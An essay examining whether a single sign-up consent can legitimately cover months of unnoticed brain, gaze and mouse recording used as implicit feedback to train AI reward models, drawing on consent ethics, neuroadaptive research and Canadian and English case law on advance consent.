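# Informed consent when feedback for training AI is collected without the person noticing

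## What is the problem with agreeing once and being measured for months?

Informed consent is agreement given freely by a person who is able to decide and adequately understands what she is agreeing to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts how it became central to medical ethics during the twentieth century, replacing an older ethos in which patients trusted the doctor to know best. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, made voluntary consent "absolutely essential" in research on human beings. Technology companies have since borrowed the outward form of consent. People press "I agree" when they set up an app, and the company treats that as permission for what follows.

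AI developers have a particular use for such permission because they train their systems partly on how people react. Explicit feedback is a judgement the developer asks for, such as a rating or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is a judgement the developer infers from a person's gaze, pulse or brain activity, without the person setting out to give one. Sensors can gather implicit feedback by passive collection, which means recording that, once switched on, runs without any action by the person. Usually the person agrees at the start, and the company takes that single agreement, known as one-time consent, to cover all later collection and use. It is unclear whether one-time consent can make months of unnoticed recording, and the use of those recordings for training, legitimate.

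### The earpiece

In a hypothetical case, a woman buys a wireless earpiece with sensors that pick up her brain activity. On day one she accepts the maker's terms, which cover recording this activity and using it to train a model. She wears the earpiece eight hours a day for a year, mostly for calls and music, while the maker trains its model on the recordings. The earpiece is a passive brain-computer interface, which means it reads her brain activity without her trying to control anything with it. The model might be a reward model, which predicts what outputs people prefer and is used to train another model.

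Suppose the earpiece takes ten readings a second. That is 36,000 an hour, 288,000 in an eight-hour day and about 105 million in a year, all under one agreement. Ten a second is a low figure, because the fastest brain waves that consumer devices are designed to detect run at up to 80 cycles a second, and a sensor has to take more than 160 samples a second to register a wave that fast.

The number of readings does not by itself make a single consent inadequate. Someone who lends a neighbour a car for a year does not consent to each turn of the wheels, and nobody thinks they should. Asking for consent to each reading is also impossible, since nobody can say yes ten times a second. But the person being recorded spends perhaps five minutes on the sign-up screen and is then recorded for 2,920 hours. Most of those hours will be dull, but some will contain a quarrel or a call from the doctor, and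 on day one she could not have said which.

The case is invented, but most of its parts exist. Pero (2026), in *Neurable's Wireless Headphones Track How Close Your Brain Is to Burnout*, describes $499 headphones that use electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the skin. They run for 12 hours on a charge with the EEG on, enough for an eight-hour day. TechRadar's *Atlas promises 'a new generation of brain wearable'* covers another $499 device, worn behind the ear, that measures stress, attention and energy. *Earable Platform with Integrated Simultaneous EEG Sensing and Auditory Stimulation* (2026) describes a research prototype that sits inside the ear canal. Its designers built it for long-term wear and think it could become a consumer earphone.

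Neurable says in *How EEG in Headphones Works* (2026) that it trained its AI on EEG from everyday use by consumers, because laboratory data don't capture brain activity on a commute or after eight hours in headphones. Its *Privacy Policy* (2026) says the company removes identifiers from users' data and pools the data to train and improve its models.

Neurable handles consent differently from the hypothetical maker, though. Under Neurable's *Terms of Service* (2026), pressing "I agree" does not count as consent to the collection of neural data. The app asks for that consent separately, the user can withdraw it, and a later change to the terms cannot widen the use of neural data without separate consent. This is an improvement on the earpiece, where one press covers everything, but the difficulty remains because the user still agrees on the first day to recording that may continue for months.

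Pero notes that hair interferes with the signal from home EEG devices and that their real-time readings can be unreliable. Consent still matters, because a company can train on noisy estimates, and even the wrong ones are guesses about a person's mood made from measurements of her body.

### What consent changes

*The Moral Magic of Consent* (Hurd, 1996) helps explain why the maker needs permission. It compares consent to magic because a nod can make permissible an act that would otherwise wrong someone. For example, cutting someone's hair is an assault unless they consent.

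Healey (2018) argues in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action* that a person who consents cancels a duty that another party owed to her in particular, so that party no longer wrongs her by acting. The act may still be wrong for other reasons. If X lets Y eat her salad, but Y has promised Z not to touch it, Y still wrongs Z by eating it. Y may also owe X other duties that her consent doesn't cancel. Healey gives the example of a patient who agrees to either of two operations. The surgeon would still wrong her by choosing the one he believes is worse for her. In the earpiece case, even flawless consent releases the maker only from its duty not to record this woman's brain and train on the result. The maker would still wrong her by leaving the recordings unprotected.

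The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy limits the consent requirement to substantial interventions in a person's body or private sphere. It suggests that a doctor who studies a mole on a patient's cheek from across the desk may violate nothing. A single EEG reading seems about as slight, since it causes no pain and the maker can learn almost nothing from it alone. But the maker can assemble a year of readings into a portrait of how one person responds to her work, the people she is with and her entertainment. If anything here needs consent, it is this accumulation, which is also the hardest part for her to foresee on the first day.

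Consent has its effect only if it is valid. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, reports five conditions that bioethicists commonly require, and Jacobson, Bentley and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical dilemmas posed by mobile health and machine learning in psychiatry research*, give nearly the same five for studies that collect data through phones. For the earpiece they come to this:

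- Capacity: the wearer is able to understand the matter and decide about it.
- Disclosure: the maker tells her what it will record and why, along with the risks, the benefits and the alternatives.
- Understanding: she takes in what the maker has told her.
- Voluntariness: nobody forces or pressures her into agreeing.
- Authorisation: she actually gives permission, which is more than wanting the product or knowing about the recording.

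The last condition is easy to overlook. *Informed Consent: II. Meaning and Elements*, an encyclopedia article, reproduces the longer list by the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, which treats deciding in favour of a plan and authorising it as separate elements. A buyer can decide that she wants the earpiece, and press whatever button she must to hear her music, without thinking that she is permitting a company to train on her brain activity.

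Faden and Beauchamp (1986) distinguish two senses of informed consent in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a person knowingly and freely gives another party permission. The second is effective consent, which satisfies the rules of an institution such as a hospital or a court. Either can occur without the other, and pressing "I agree" may well be effective consent without autonomous authorisation.

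Philosophers also disagree about how much the wearer has to understand. Faden and Beauchamp are among those who think she must understand the purposes, risks, benefits and alternatives. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, think she only needs to know that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. On their view, she could give valid consent with only a vague idea of what a reward model is, as long as the maker had properly disclosed the rest.

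Even if consent requires little understanding, the maker must still disclose the training. Dougherty describes a physician who fails to mention that removing the prostate causes sterility, and a patient who signs although he is unwilling to become sterile. The physician cannot appeal to the signature, because his own omission led the patient to sign. Likewise, an earpiece maker that didn't disclose the training could not appeal to the agreement of customers who would have refused if they had known. Customers who would not have minded have a lesser complaint, that the maker was negligent in risking that they would.

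All five conditions concern the agreement, and none requires the person to notice the act when it happens. This hardly matters for a haircut, because the customer agrees only minutes before and is sitting in the chair. But the earpiece can measure someone eleven months after they agreed to it.

### What the wearer may not know

"She was unaware of it" can mean several things, and treating them as the same causes much confusion. Suppose a friend asks the wearer in month seven whether her earpiece records anything.

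She might answer that it doesn't, and that it's for music. In that case she lacks standing knowledge that she is enrolled, meaning knowledge she could recall when asked even if she seldom thought about it. Perhaps she never read the screen, or read it and forgot.

She might instead answer that yes, it records her brain activity and the company trains on it, and add that she had not thought about this for weeks. She still has her standing knowledge, but she lacks moment-to-moment awareness that the earpiece is recording. This is probably normal for anyone who wears a sensor every day, and product design can reduce awareness further by removing reminders such as the start of a recording session. Pero reports that Neurable's new headphones take readings whenever the customer has them on, whereas collection used to happen only in specific sessions.

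Or she might know that the earpiece is recording, because a small light is on, but not know what the maker infers from the signal. She thinks it tracks her focus, while the maker also estimates whether she disliked the last thing she heard. Jacobson and colleagues link this kind of ignorance to passive collection in particular. Because participants do nothing to produce the data, they are less likely to be fully aware of how researchers can turn it into a detailed picture of their behaviour that might identify them.

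Each kind of ignorance needs a different remedy. A light can show her when she is being recorded, but it does not explain what the maker infers from the recording. A monthly message would remind her that the device records her, though she would forget again within hours. Ignorance of what the maker infers is the hardest to remedy, because she cannot find this out by paying attention. A person who presses a thumbs-down button knows that she has given a judgement and what it was, but if a model classifies her brain activity as displeasure, she may not have noticed any displeasure and has nothing to check the classification against.

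### Passive is not the same as covert

A rival company could sell the same earpiece as ordinary headphones and never mention the sensors. Its recordings would be identical, and its customers, like the wearer in the first case, would notice nothing while the recording ran. Both companies would be collecting passively, but the rival would also be collecting covertly because it never asked the people it records, which is plainly worse. Neurable relies on the same distinction. Molnar (2025), in *Neurable's Neuroethics Compass*, says that the company trains on "consented, de-identified neurodata" and does no covert sensing, while its headphones collect passively all day.

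In practice, collection can be partly open and partly covert. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person consents to an act under some description of it, and a maker may ask about one use without mentioning another. If the sign-up screen describes recording only as a way "to show you your focus score", the recording is open but its use for training is covert. Psychologists have long run studies with a similar structure, in which the experiment begins while the participant waits in the corridor for what she believes is a different one. She has agreed to take part in research, but not in that experiment. Some bioethicists accept forms of the practice and others condemn it.

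The maker also can't treat her continued use of the headphones as consent. Silence can express consent when everyone knows what it means, as when a patient holds still while a nurse approaches with a syringe. No such convention exists for wearing headphones, and the wearer doesn't notice the measurement, whereas the patient can see the syringe.

### Two simple answers

The simplest defence of the maker is that a valid signature covers everything it names. Adults often make long commitments with a single decision, and if every agreement lapsed once attention wandered, people could not authorise anything that lasts. This defence also rightly excludes covert cases, since a signature cannot cover what the maker never named. But calling the signature "valid" assumes that the wearer understood and authorised the recording, which is what is in doubt. The defence also makes the signature sound more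 final than it is. In medicine, a patient's refusal overrides her earlier consent, even if she consented repeatedly before changing her mind. The wearer's initial consent therefore holds only until she objects, and if she has forgotten the recording, she has little occasion to object.

The opposite view, that no signature can cover what goes unnoticed, seems too strong. It rests on the idea that consent gives people control over what others do to them, and that nobody controls what she does not perceive. But patients consent to operations that they sleep through. Dougherty argues that a person can apparently consent even to a surprise without knowing what it will be, and if so, being unaware at the time cannot be what invalidates consent. The view also treats a maker that asked for consent the same as one that collected feedback secretly.

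## How do unnoticed reactions become training data?

When the earpiece's wearer pressed "I agree", she allowed the maker to record her brain signals and use them to train another system. To do this, the maker has to clean the signals, estimate from them whether she liked what she heard, and use those estimates to change how the other system behaves.

Developers turn to unnoticed reactions because users seldom rate answers. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up, and those who do may not be typical. It also cites earlier research suggesting that frequent requests for ratings make people less satisfied. Search engines and recommender systems learn from clicks instead, but people reading a chatbot's answer rarely click on anything. Developers can pay annotators to compare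 answers, but this is slow and expensive. Reactions take no effort from the user, and in principle a developer could collect them from everyone.

### From a sensor to an updated model

Suppose the earpiece has a voice assistant, and the maker wants to know which of two answers the wearer preferred. The sensor records her brain activity as a stream of voltages. Software filters out unwanted frequencies and disturbances such as eye blinks, then extracts the second or so of signal after each event of interest. The maker therefore also has to keep a log of what she heard and when, both to locate those segments and to work out what she was reacting to.

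A program called a decoder then turns each cleaned segment of the recording into an estimate, such as an 80% probability that the person noticed an error. Developers train the decoder on segments for which they already have the right answer, for example from button presses or from their own knowledge of which events were errors. A system that uses implicit feedback therefore usually starts with labels that somebody supplied on purpose.

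If the decoder's estimate is more favourable for answer A than for answer B, the software stores an inferred preference, "A over B". The entry looks the same as one from a paid annotator who deliberately chose A. The developer can then use many such entries to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The usual training rule, which Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, apply to brain recordings, is to reduce this quantity for every pair:

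log(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Here s_A is the score of the preferred answer and s_B is the score of the rejected one. The quantity is about 0.13 if the model scores A two points above B, and about 2.13 if it scores A two points below B. In the second case, training pushes s_A up relative to s_B.

Finally, the developer adjusts the assistant to give high-scoring answers more often. Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the stored pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Either way, the assistant's behaviour changes slightly for everyone who uses it, including people who never wore the earpiece. The wearer's contribution is then spread through the assistant's parameters and is hard to remove.

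### A cursor that learned from the people watching it

Zander, Krol and colleagues (2016) ran a small version of this process in real time in *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity*. Nineteen people wore caps with 64 EEG electrodes and watched a cursor jump between the points of a grid that had a target in one corner. For the first 600 jumps, the cursor moved at random. The researchers trained a decoder for each person on their brain responses to two kinds of these jumps, those straight towards the target and those at least 135 degrees off course. For each jump, the decoder took 512 numbers (the average signal at each of the 64 electrodes in each of eight 50-millisecond windows) and used them to classify the jump as correct or incorrect.

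In a second stage, with sixteen of the participants, the decoder's verdicts steered the cursor. When the decoder classed a jump as correct, the cursor became more likely to move in that direction again. On a four-by-four grid, it reached the target in a median of 13 jumps, compared with 27 for a cursor moving at random and 10 for a simulated cursor with perfect feedback. The brain signals therefore produced 82% of the improvement that perfect feedback did. On a six-by-six grid, for which the decoders had no training data, the cursor took 23 jumps, compared with 90 at random and 14 with perfect feedback.

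The participants did not know that they were influencing the cursor, but they had signed a consent form after the researchers told them about "the nature of the experiment" and how the recording and anonymisation would work. They also had to press one of two keys to indicate whether they judged each jump acceptable for reaching the target. The computer logged the key presses but did not use them to steer the cursor. The participants were therefore giving explicit feedback throughout, while the decoder extracted much the same judgements from their brain activity. They were like the wearer who knows that her earpiece is recording but not what the maker does with the signal.

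Zander and Krol's account for general readers, the Society for Neuroadaptive Technology's *Human-Computer Interaction*, leaves out the key presses and describes the participants as doing what humans "naturally and automatically do". The omission matters because someone who has to pass judgement every few seconds pays far more attention than someone wearing an earpiece on a bus. The experiment shows that a computer can use a person's judgement without the person knowing it does so, but it is weaker evidence that a computer can pick up judgements from people who aren't trying to make any.

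Some had also questioned whether the decoder was detecting preferences, arguing that the brain was responding to how visually striking a jump was, not to whether the person welcomed it. Krol, Pawlitzki and colleagues (2019), in *Salience versus valence in implicit cursor control*, tried to separate the two with eight initial participants and found signs of both. A developer who trained an assistant on such a signal might partly be training it to grab attention.

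### Mouse movements and gaze

Mouse movements are easier to collect than brain signals because any website can log them. Chang and colleagues hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to question chatbots about topics from Wikipedia. The workers consented to the recording and calibrated their webcams so that software could estimate where on the screen they were looking. The website then logged gaze and mouse position about ten times a second and kept no video. The workers also stated which answers they preferred, so the researchers could check their predictions against those statements. After the researchers discarded poor work and poor recordings, 59 workers remained.

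On 695 side-by-side comparisons, reward models given only the text predicted the worker's choice about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding both gaze and mouse data raised accuracy to 64%. Adding only mouse data raised it to 63%, and adding only gaze data raised it to 61%. These signals help because people tend to spend longer on an answer they like and read more of it. Mouse data is especially informative for long answers because the reader has to scroll.

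Chang and colleagues then used the predictions to train eight small language models by DPO and had GPT-4.1 mini score the results from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12 compared with the same models before DPO. Using mouse data as well increased the gain to 0.35. Adding gaze data made the predictions more accurate but reduced the gain to 0.19. The researchers suspect that the reward model had picked up noise in the webcam data. The two headline results, 64% accuracy and a gain of 0.35, therefore come from different reward models.

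Training on the workers' own stated choices gained only 0.11. This doesn't show that mouse data is more informative than a person's considered answer, because that run used a different form of DPO. The reward models' predictions came with a degree of confidence that the training could use, and the stated choices didn't. The gain from mouse data was also small, a third of a point out of ten, but it came from equipment that nearly every office worker already has.

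Chang and colleagues warn that their research might encourage companies to track mouse or even eye movements without consent. Their method adds to the temptation because its reward model needs people's reactions as an input. For each new round of training, the developer has to show users new answers and record their reactions, so a company that relied on the method would have a reason to keep recording for as long as it wanted to improve its product.

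### Reading film reviews with electrodes on

Harada and Oseki trained a language model on preferences inferred partly from EEG. They used an existing public dataset, the Zurich Cognitive Language Processing Corpus, rather than recording anyone themselves. For that dataset, 12 people had read about 400 sentences from film reviews. Each sentence was already labelled positive, neutral or negative. They arranged the sentences in pairs and counted the positive one as preferred.

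The decoder picked the "preferred" sentence 79.3% of the time from the text alone and 82.9% of the time with the EEG added. Accuracy fell to 75.4% when random noise replaced the EEG, which suggests that the brain recordings held some relevant information. The researchers then used the decoder's choices to train GPT-2-large, a small, old language model, to write positive film reviews. On the 506 pairs that had human ratings, the decoder's choices worked about as well as the ratings.

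The readers were told to work out the sentiment of each sentence, which is what the decoder would look for, so Harada and Oseki are generous in describing the method as inferring preferences while people "simply read text". The labels also didn't record what the readers liked, so someone who enjoyed a harsh review would still count as preferring praise. Most of the accuracy came from the text, with the EEG adding 3.6 percentage points. The trained model was also too positive. Given the opening of a review that asked whether anyone needed a 77-minute film to explain something, it answered "Absolutely!" and went on to praise the work.

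The reuse of the recordings matters more for consent than the accuracy does. Harada and Oseki kept to the dataset's terms, which permit research, when they used 12 readers' reactions to film reviews to train a language model with DPO. But the dataset dates from 2018, before anyone had published DPO, so the readers cannot have had this use in mind.

### Robots and games

Experiments with robots often use the error-related potential, a brain response that EEG can detect when a person sees something go wrong. It is attractive as feedback because it is involuntary and occurs within a fraction of a second.

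In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used such feedback to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and move it past obstacles. Their decoders, which were mostly 70–90% accurate, estimated p, the probability that an observer had perceived an error. The arm received a reward of 1 − p on top of its reward for the task, so an 80% chance of a perceived error would add 0.2. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts. In the same phase, an arm with only rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions never succeeded, and one with a detailed, hand-written reward succeeded in 54% of attempts.

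The researchers replayed EEG from a public dataset in which 12 people had watched a robot make mistakes, rather than recording people as they watched this arm. The experiment shows that signals of this quality can guide learning, but a live observer might get bored, look away or disagree about what counts as a mistake.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025) used the same 12 people's data to test how much weight the brain signal should have. The researchers set the total reward to the task reward plus α(0.5 − p), where α is the weight and p is the probability of a perceived error. With α at 0.3, an 80% chance of a perceived error would reduce the arm's reward by 0.09. The success rate was 22% without brain feedback, 37% with α at 0.3 and 14% with α at 0.5. The researchers attribute the drop to noise in the signal, which at high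 weights seems to have made the arm too cautious to finish the task. In the earlier experiment, however, the heaviest weight tested, 0.7, worked best, so developers can't simply carry a weight over from one task to another.

Other researchers use functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which measures blood flow in the brain by shining infrared light through the forehead. It tolerates movement better than EEG, but the signal lags by five to seven seconds. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people who watched or guided a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. They trained decoders to estimate from the signal how well the arm, lander or bird was doing. The average F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was 67% for telling good performance from bad (50% by chance) and 46% for telling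 three levels apart (33% by chance).

When Santaniello and colleagues tested the decoders on people whose data had not been used in training, the good-or-bad scores dropped to between 44% and 54%, which is roughly chance. Training on a fifth of the new person's data raised the scores to between 52% and 57%. The team did not use the signals to train a robot or game player. Participants called watching some of the games "boring", which the researchers think may have weakened the signal. That would be a problem for any device that records all day, since much of an ordinary day is boring.

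*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) uses passive fNIRS signals to shape a robot's behaviour from a limited set of stored data. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) describes a model that predicts, from an image of a road scene, the brain response the scene would evoke. The prediction forms part of the reward for a self-driving system, so nobody has to wear an EEG cap during that training. Developers can therefore record people for less time, but a model built from a person's reactions can keep supplying feedback after she has stopped wearing the sensor.

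### How accurate does a decoder have to be?

A decoder that is right 64% of the time will often misjudge what one person thought of one answer, but it may still be good enough for training. Suppose 101 people react to the same two answers, all of them prefer the same one, and the decoder's errors are independent of each other. The majority of its guesses will then be right more than 99% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because people disagree and errors can have shared causes, such as a layout that draws everyone's eye. Still, the benefit of combining many guesses helps explain why Kim, Shin and Lee saw learning even with the weaker decoders. A developer with many users can start collecting reactions before it has an accurate decoder, and users can't rely on the decoder's inaccuracy to keep their reactions from being useful for training.

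Keeping the decoder accurate over time is harder. According to an abstract in the Society for Neuroadaptive Technology's *The Fifth Neuroadaptive Technology Conference* (2026), EEG signals drift, and a fixed decoder soon gets worse. According to another abstract, slipping headsets are a major cause of failure outside the laboratory. The earpiece's maker might therefore have to ask the wearer for a few deliberate ratings every so often to recalibrate its decoder. The requests might annoy her, but they would also remind her that the device is recording.

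Sensor position also matters. A third study at the conference compared a single in-ear channel with 32 scalp channels in 20 people, and the strongest correlation was about 0.54. Its researchers call in-ear EEG a "coarse approximation" of scalp activity. Results from a 64-electrode cap in a quiet room are therefore weak evidence of what an earpiece could detect.

### Provoking a reaction in order to learn from it

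In the cursor experiment, each jump moved the cursor and also produced a brain response that the software could learn from. *Cognitive and Affective Probing for Neuroergonomics* (Krol and Zander, 2019) calls such an action a cognitive probe. The computer either performs the action in order to learn from the brain's response, or learns from the response to something it was going to do anyway. For example, it might play a sound to find out how busy someone is, or use her responses to ordinary notifications to learn which ones overload her. The software uses each response to update its model of the person, and the model can then help it select the next probe.

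Zander and colleagues imagine an electronic book that monitors the reader's responses as the story unfolds and rewrites the coming pages to suit them. The reader need not know that the system exists. The earpiece's assistant could do something similar in conversation. It could mention a politician or change its tone of voice, record what happened in the wearer's brain, and choose its next remark accordingly, while she noticed only the conversation.

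Because probes can be hidden and people may be unable to suppress their responses, Krol and Zander conclude that full disclosure and informed consent are necessary and that the data should belong to the person. Zander and colleagues had already called the reliance on automatic responses "a potential danger to informed consent", and wrote that users should always have access to full information about the system's goals and actions. The final report on a related DFG project, *The Reality and Limitations of Implicit Control based on Passive Brain-Computer Interfacing*, goes further, stating that people cannot prevent a computer from detecting and using their emotional states. This overstates what the technology can do, given how often decoders fail, and people who remember that they are wearing the device can take it off.

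The warning about consent is still sound. Someone who doesn't want to reveal her opinion of a politician can normally decline to answer a question about it. A probe bypasses that choice, because she never hears a question and her brain may respond anyway. If the sign-up screen said only "we record your reactions", she also hasn't agreed to have her conversations arranged to produce those reactions. The maker could tell users about the probing without announcing each probe, as a teacher can warn a class to expect surprise tests.

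### What is still in the laboratory and what is being built

Most of this remains laboratory work, and the experiments with the cursor, the chatbots and the games used short sessions with people who had agreed to the recording. Lea Rabe, a speaker at the Society for Neuroadaptive Technology's 2026 conference, observed that much of the research has not left controlled settings, although people had described real-world applications as imminent. A pilot study at the same conference, the closest of these to the earpiece, used EEG to estimate mental workload and agreement while people talked with an AI. The workload decoder transferred fairly well to conversation, but the agreement decoder had trouble identifying when a person was evaluating something, because nothing in free conversation clearly marks those moments.

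The largest effort to get past these obstacles is Neuroadaptivity for Autonomous Systems (NAFAS), a four-year, 30-million-euro project that began in late 2023. Germany's federal cybersecurity innovation agency funds it, and Zander Labs, a company Krol co-founded, is developing the technology. By April 2026 the project had completed its first phase, which focused on collecting data, building decoders that work without individual set-up, and making mobile hardware.

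Zander Labs says the project should enable AI to learn directly from the human brain and "understand human values". The company plans to base its decoders on 4,000 sets of recordings so that they work on new people without calibration, which Santaniello and colleagues' decoders failed to do. It is also developing comfortable electrodes and small amplifiers for prolonged everyday use. If all of this works, it will remove the cap and the calibration session, which are much of what now makes brain recording hard to overlook.

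The company also plans to build the decoders into the hardware, so that no raw brain activity leaves the device. This protects the wearer, because raw recordings could later reveal information that nobody was looking for at the time. But a reward model can be trained on the decoded judgements alone, and those have to leave the device to train a model elsewhere. The wearer would have less to consent to, but she would still have to consent to the use of her judgements.

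Zander Labs promotes unawareness as an advantage in its publicity. In *Harnessing the power of the human brain*, the company says it used the brain's judgement signal as a reward function in the cursor experiment, and that a user "need not even be aware" of communicating anything. The founders' papers describe this unawareness as a danger to consent. Both descriptions are fair, because people can easily give a signal without realising it when giving it takes no effort.

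Neurable already trains its own models on customers' EEG, but using the output of such models to train a chatbot on what people like would be a further step. Mouse tracking faces fewer obstacles than any of the brain-based methods, because it needs no new device or calibration, and people see no sign that a website is logging their mouse movements.

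## Can a person consent now to what they will not notice later?

The woman with the earpiece accepted the maker's terms on day one. By month seven she goes whole days without thinking about the recording, and it seems odd to say she is consenting to it. The argument from unawareness turns this feeling into a reason for thinking that her consent has run out:

1. Consent to something is valid only if the person is able to refuse it.
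2. People can refuse only what they are aware of.
3. The wearer is not aware of the recording while it goes on.
4. Therefore her consent does not cover the recording.

The link between consent and the ability to refuse has good support. In *Some limits of informed consent*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2003) points out that prisoners and soldiers often have an ordinary capacity to consent but are unable to refuse, which undermines any "consent" they offer. For O'Neill, asking for consent is meant to provide reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the person, and agreement from someone who could not refuse doesn't provide that assurance.

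But O'Neill's prisoner cannot refuse when someone asks him, whereas the wearer could have closed the app on day one and returned the earpiece. To criticize the maker over month seven, a critic has to claim that the wearer must be able to refuse at every moment during the recording. That is a stronger claim than the prisoner example supports.

The word "aware" is also ambiguous. If it means moment-to-moment awareness, people can refuse things they are not aware of. A man at work can cancel his newspaper delivery with no newspaper in front of him, because he has standing knowledge that he subscribes. If "aware" means having this standing knowledge, people can refuse only what they are aware of, but the wearer may well be aware of the recording, since she could describe it to a friend who asked. The argument therefore works only against a maker whose customer has forgotten the recording or never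 knew of it.

### The patient under anaesthetic

Surgery is a counterexample to the stronger claim about refusal. A patient who agrees on Monday to a hip replacement on Tuesday can't refuse anything during the operation, because she is unconscious. Yet nobody thinks the surgeon should wake her partway through to ask whether she still consents.

The law on surgical consent is consistent with the idea that a person can consent now to what they will not notice later. *Liberalizing consent* reproduces the rules that India's Supreme Court set for medical treatment, including surgery. They largely match the conditions that bioethicists set for any valid consent, though the doctor need not mention remote risks that might frighten a patient out of treatment she needs. Everything the rules require happens before surgery begins, and none of them concerns what the patient has in mind during the operation.

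So valid consent can't always require the ability to refuse throughout, or most surgery would be assault. In one respect the wearer is better placed than the patient, because she is awake and can take the earpiece out whenever she thinks to.

That still does not vindicate the maker, because the wearer lacks most of the protections that make it safe for a surgical patient to give up the power to refuse for a few hours.

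### What protects the patient

The patient agrees to a named act. If she agrees to a hip replacement and the surgeon also removes a mole, he has gone beyond what she permitted. O'Neill gives the example of Alder Hey, an English hospital where some parents who had consented to the removal of tissue objected that they had never consented to the removal of organs. Organs are made of tissue, but O'Neill thinks the parents were right as a point of logic. Consenting to an act under one description does not automatically mean consenting to everything the description implies or the act will cause, because the person may not be aware of those implications or effects.

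The wearer's position resembles the parents'. She may have agreed to the recording of "brain activity" without realising that this included her reaction to a call from her sister, or to "product improvement" without realising that this included training a chatbot's reward model. O'Neill (2001) warned in an earlier article, *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, that consent may justify even less than it used to as new technologies store and handle personal data.

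An operation also has a known end, after which the patient wakes up, finds a scar and can ask what happened. The earpiece records its wearer for 2,920 hours a year, and no similar moment follows the recording. But a long duration doesn't by itself make consent invalid. Someone who has a pacemaker fitted agrees once to a device that may run unnoticed for ten years, and her consent remains valid after she stops thinking about it.

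The pacemaker patient's doctors have a professional duty to look after her. This duty matters most in situations the consent form doesn't cover, since no form can describe everything. A surgeon who finds something unexpected has to decide what to do based on what would be good for the patient. The earpiece's maker also has to make choices that its terms leave open, such as which emotions to decode and how long to keep the recordings. But it has no comparable duty to put the wearer first, and it will be tempted to choose whatever is best for its model.

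Finally, the patient usually benefits from her operation. The wearer gets her music and perhaps a focus score, but the training mainly benefits the maker and other users. This difference doesn't settle the question either, because a living kidney donor validly consents to an operation under anaesthetic that does her own body no good. But she has agreed to a specific operation that is over within hours, and the surgeons still owe her a duty of care.

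When a person can't refuse during an act, something else has to keep the act within bounds she would accept. This may be limits set in advance or a duty on whoever is acting to look after her, and the kidney donor has both. The pacemaker patient's device has no fixed end, but it does one named thing for her benefit under medical supervision. The wearer has only loose limits, and nobody has a duty to look after her. Her main protection is her power to stop, which she can use only if she remembers the recording.

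### *R v JA*

Canadian law treats sexual activity very differently from surgery. In *R v JA* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada considered whether someone can consent in advance to sexual activity while unconscious. According to *Marriage and Advance Consent to Sex* (Koshan, 2016), a woman known as K.D. agreed to let her long-term partner, J.A., choke her, understanding that she might pass out. She estimated that she was unconscious for less than three minutes. When she came round, her hands were tied and he was performing a sexual act on her. She told the police that she had not consented to this act, but later retracted the complaint.

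The trial judge convicted J.A. of sexual assault. On appeal, all three Ontario judges found the evidence too weak to prove that K.D. had not agreed beforehand. Two of them also held that such an agreement would be legally valid, so the court overturned the conviction. The Supreme Court restored the conviction by six votes to three. It ruled only on the legal question of whether K.D.'s agreement would have been valid if she had given it.

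Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin, writing for the majority, held that it would not. OJEN's *Top Five 2011*, a summary for schools, quotes the central holding that a person must be "conscious throughout the sexual activity". Koshan's *Consciousness and Consent in Sexual Assault Cases*, published on ABlawg soon after the ruling, sets out the majority's reasons. Canada's Criminal Code lets people revoke consent during sex, and an unconscious person can't do so. The Code also expects the accused to take reasonable steps to find out whether the other person is consenting, and it is hard to see what steps he could take with someone unconscious. If he goes beyond what she agreed to, she will probably never know. The majority rejected the comparison with surgery because Parliament had chosen specific rules for sexual assault.

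Justice Morris Fish, writing for the three dissenters, objected that K.D. had said yes and the Crown wanted the court to treat her yes as a no. He thought this deprived women of the freedom to choose sexual experiences that do no proven harm, and would criminalize kissing a sleeping partner even with the partner's express permission. Under the Code, no consent is "obtained" from a person who is incapable of consenting. Fish took this to mean that a person can't give consent while unconscious, and argued that consent given earlier stays in force until the person revokes it. Xtra Magazine's *Supreme Court rules in advance-consent-to-sex case* quotes his remark that nobody had suggested K.D. revoked hers "by words or conduct, or even in her own mind".

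Fish accepted that advance consent is no defence for a partner who exceeds it. Koshan objects that Fish never explained how an unconscious person could revoke her consent, or later prove that her partner had exceeded it. Koshan is not neutral, having served on the committee that prepared a women's legal organisation's arguments in the case. The majority reached the outcome the organisation wanted. But the objection is good, and Koshan allows that advance consent might be acceptable with adequate legal safeguards.

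The law in England and Wales presumes that a sleeping or unconscious person did not consent, but the defendant can produce evidence that she did. In *R v White* (2010), which Koshan describes, a man had photographed himself in sexual activity with a former partner, who testified that she had agreed to neither the activity nor the photographs and must have been asleep. The jury asked whether consent would be "still current" if she had given it before falling asleep. The Court of Appeal thought it would. Canada's Parliament has since moved further in the opposite direction. Under the current text of Department of Justice Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985), which Parliament amended in 2018, consent to sexual activity must be present when the activity takes place, and an unconscious person gives none.

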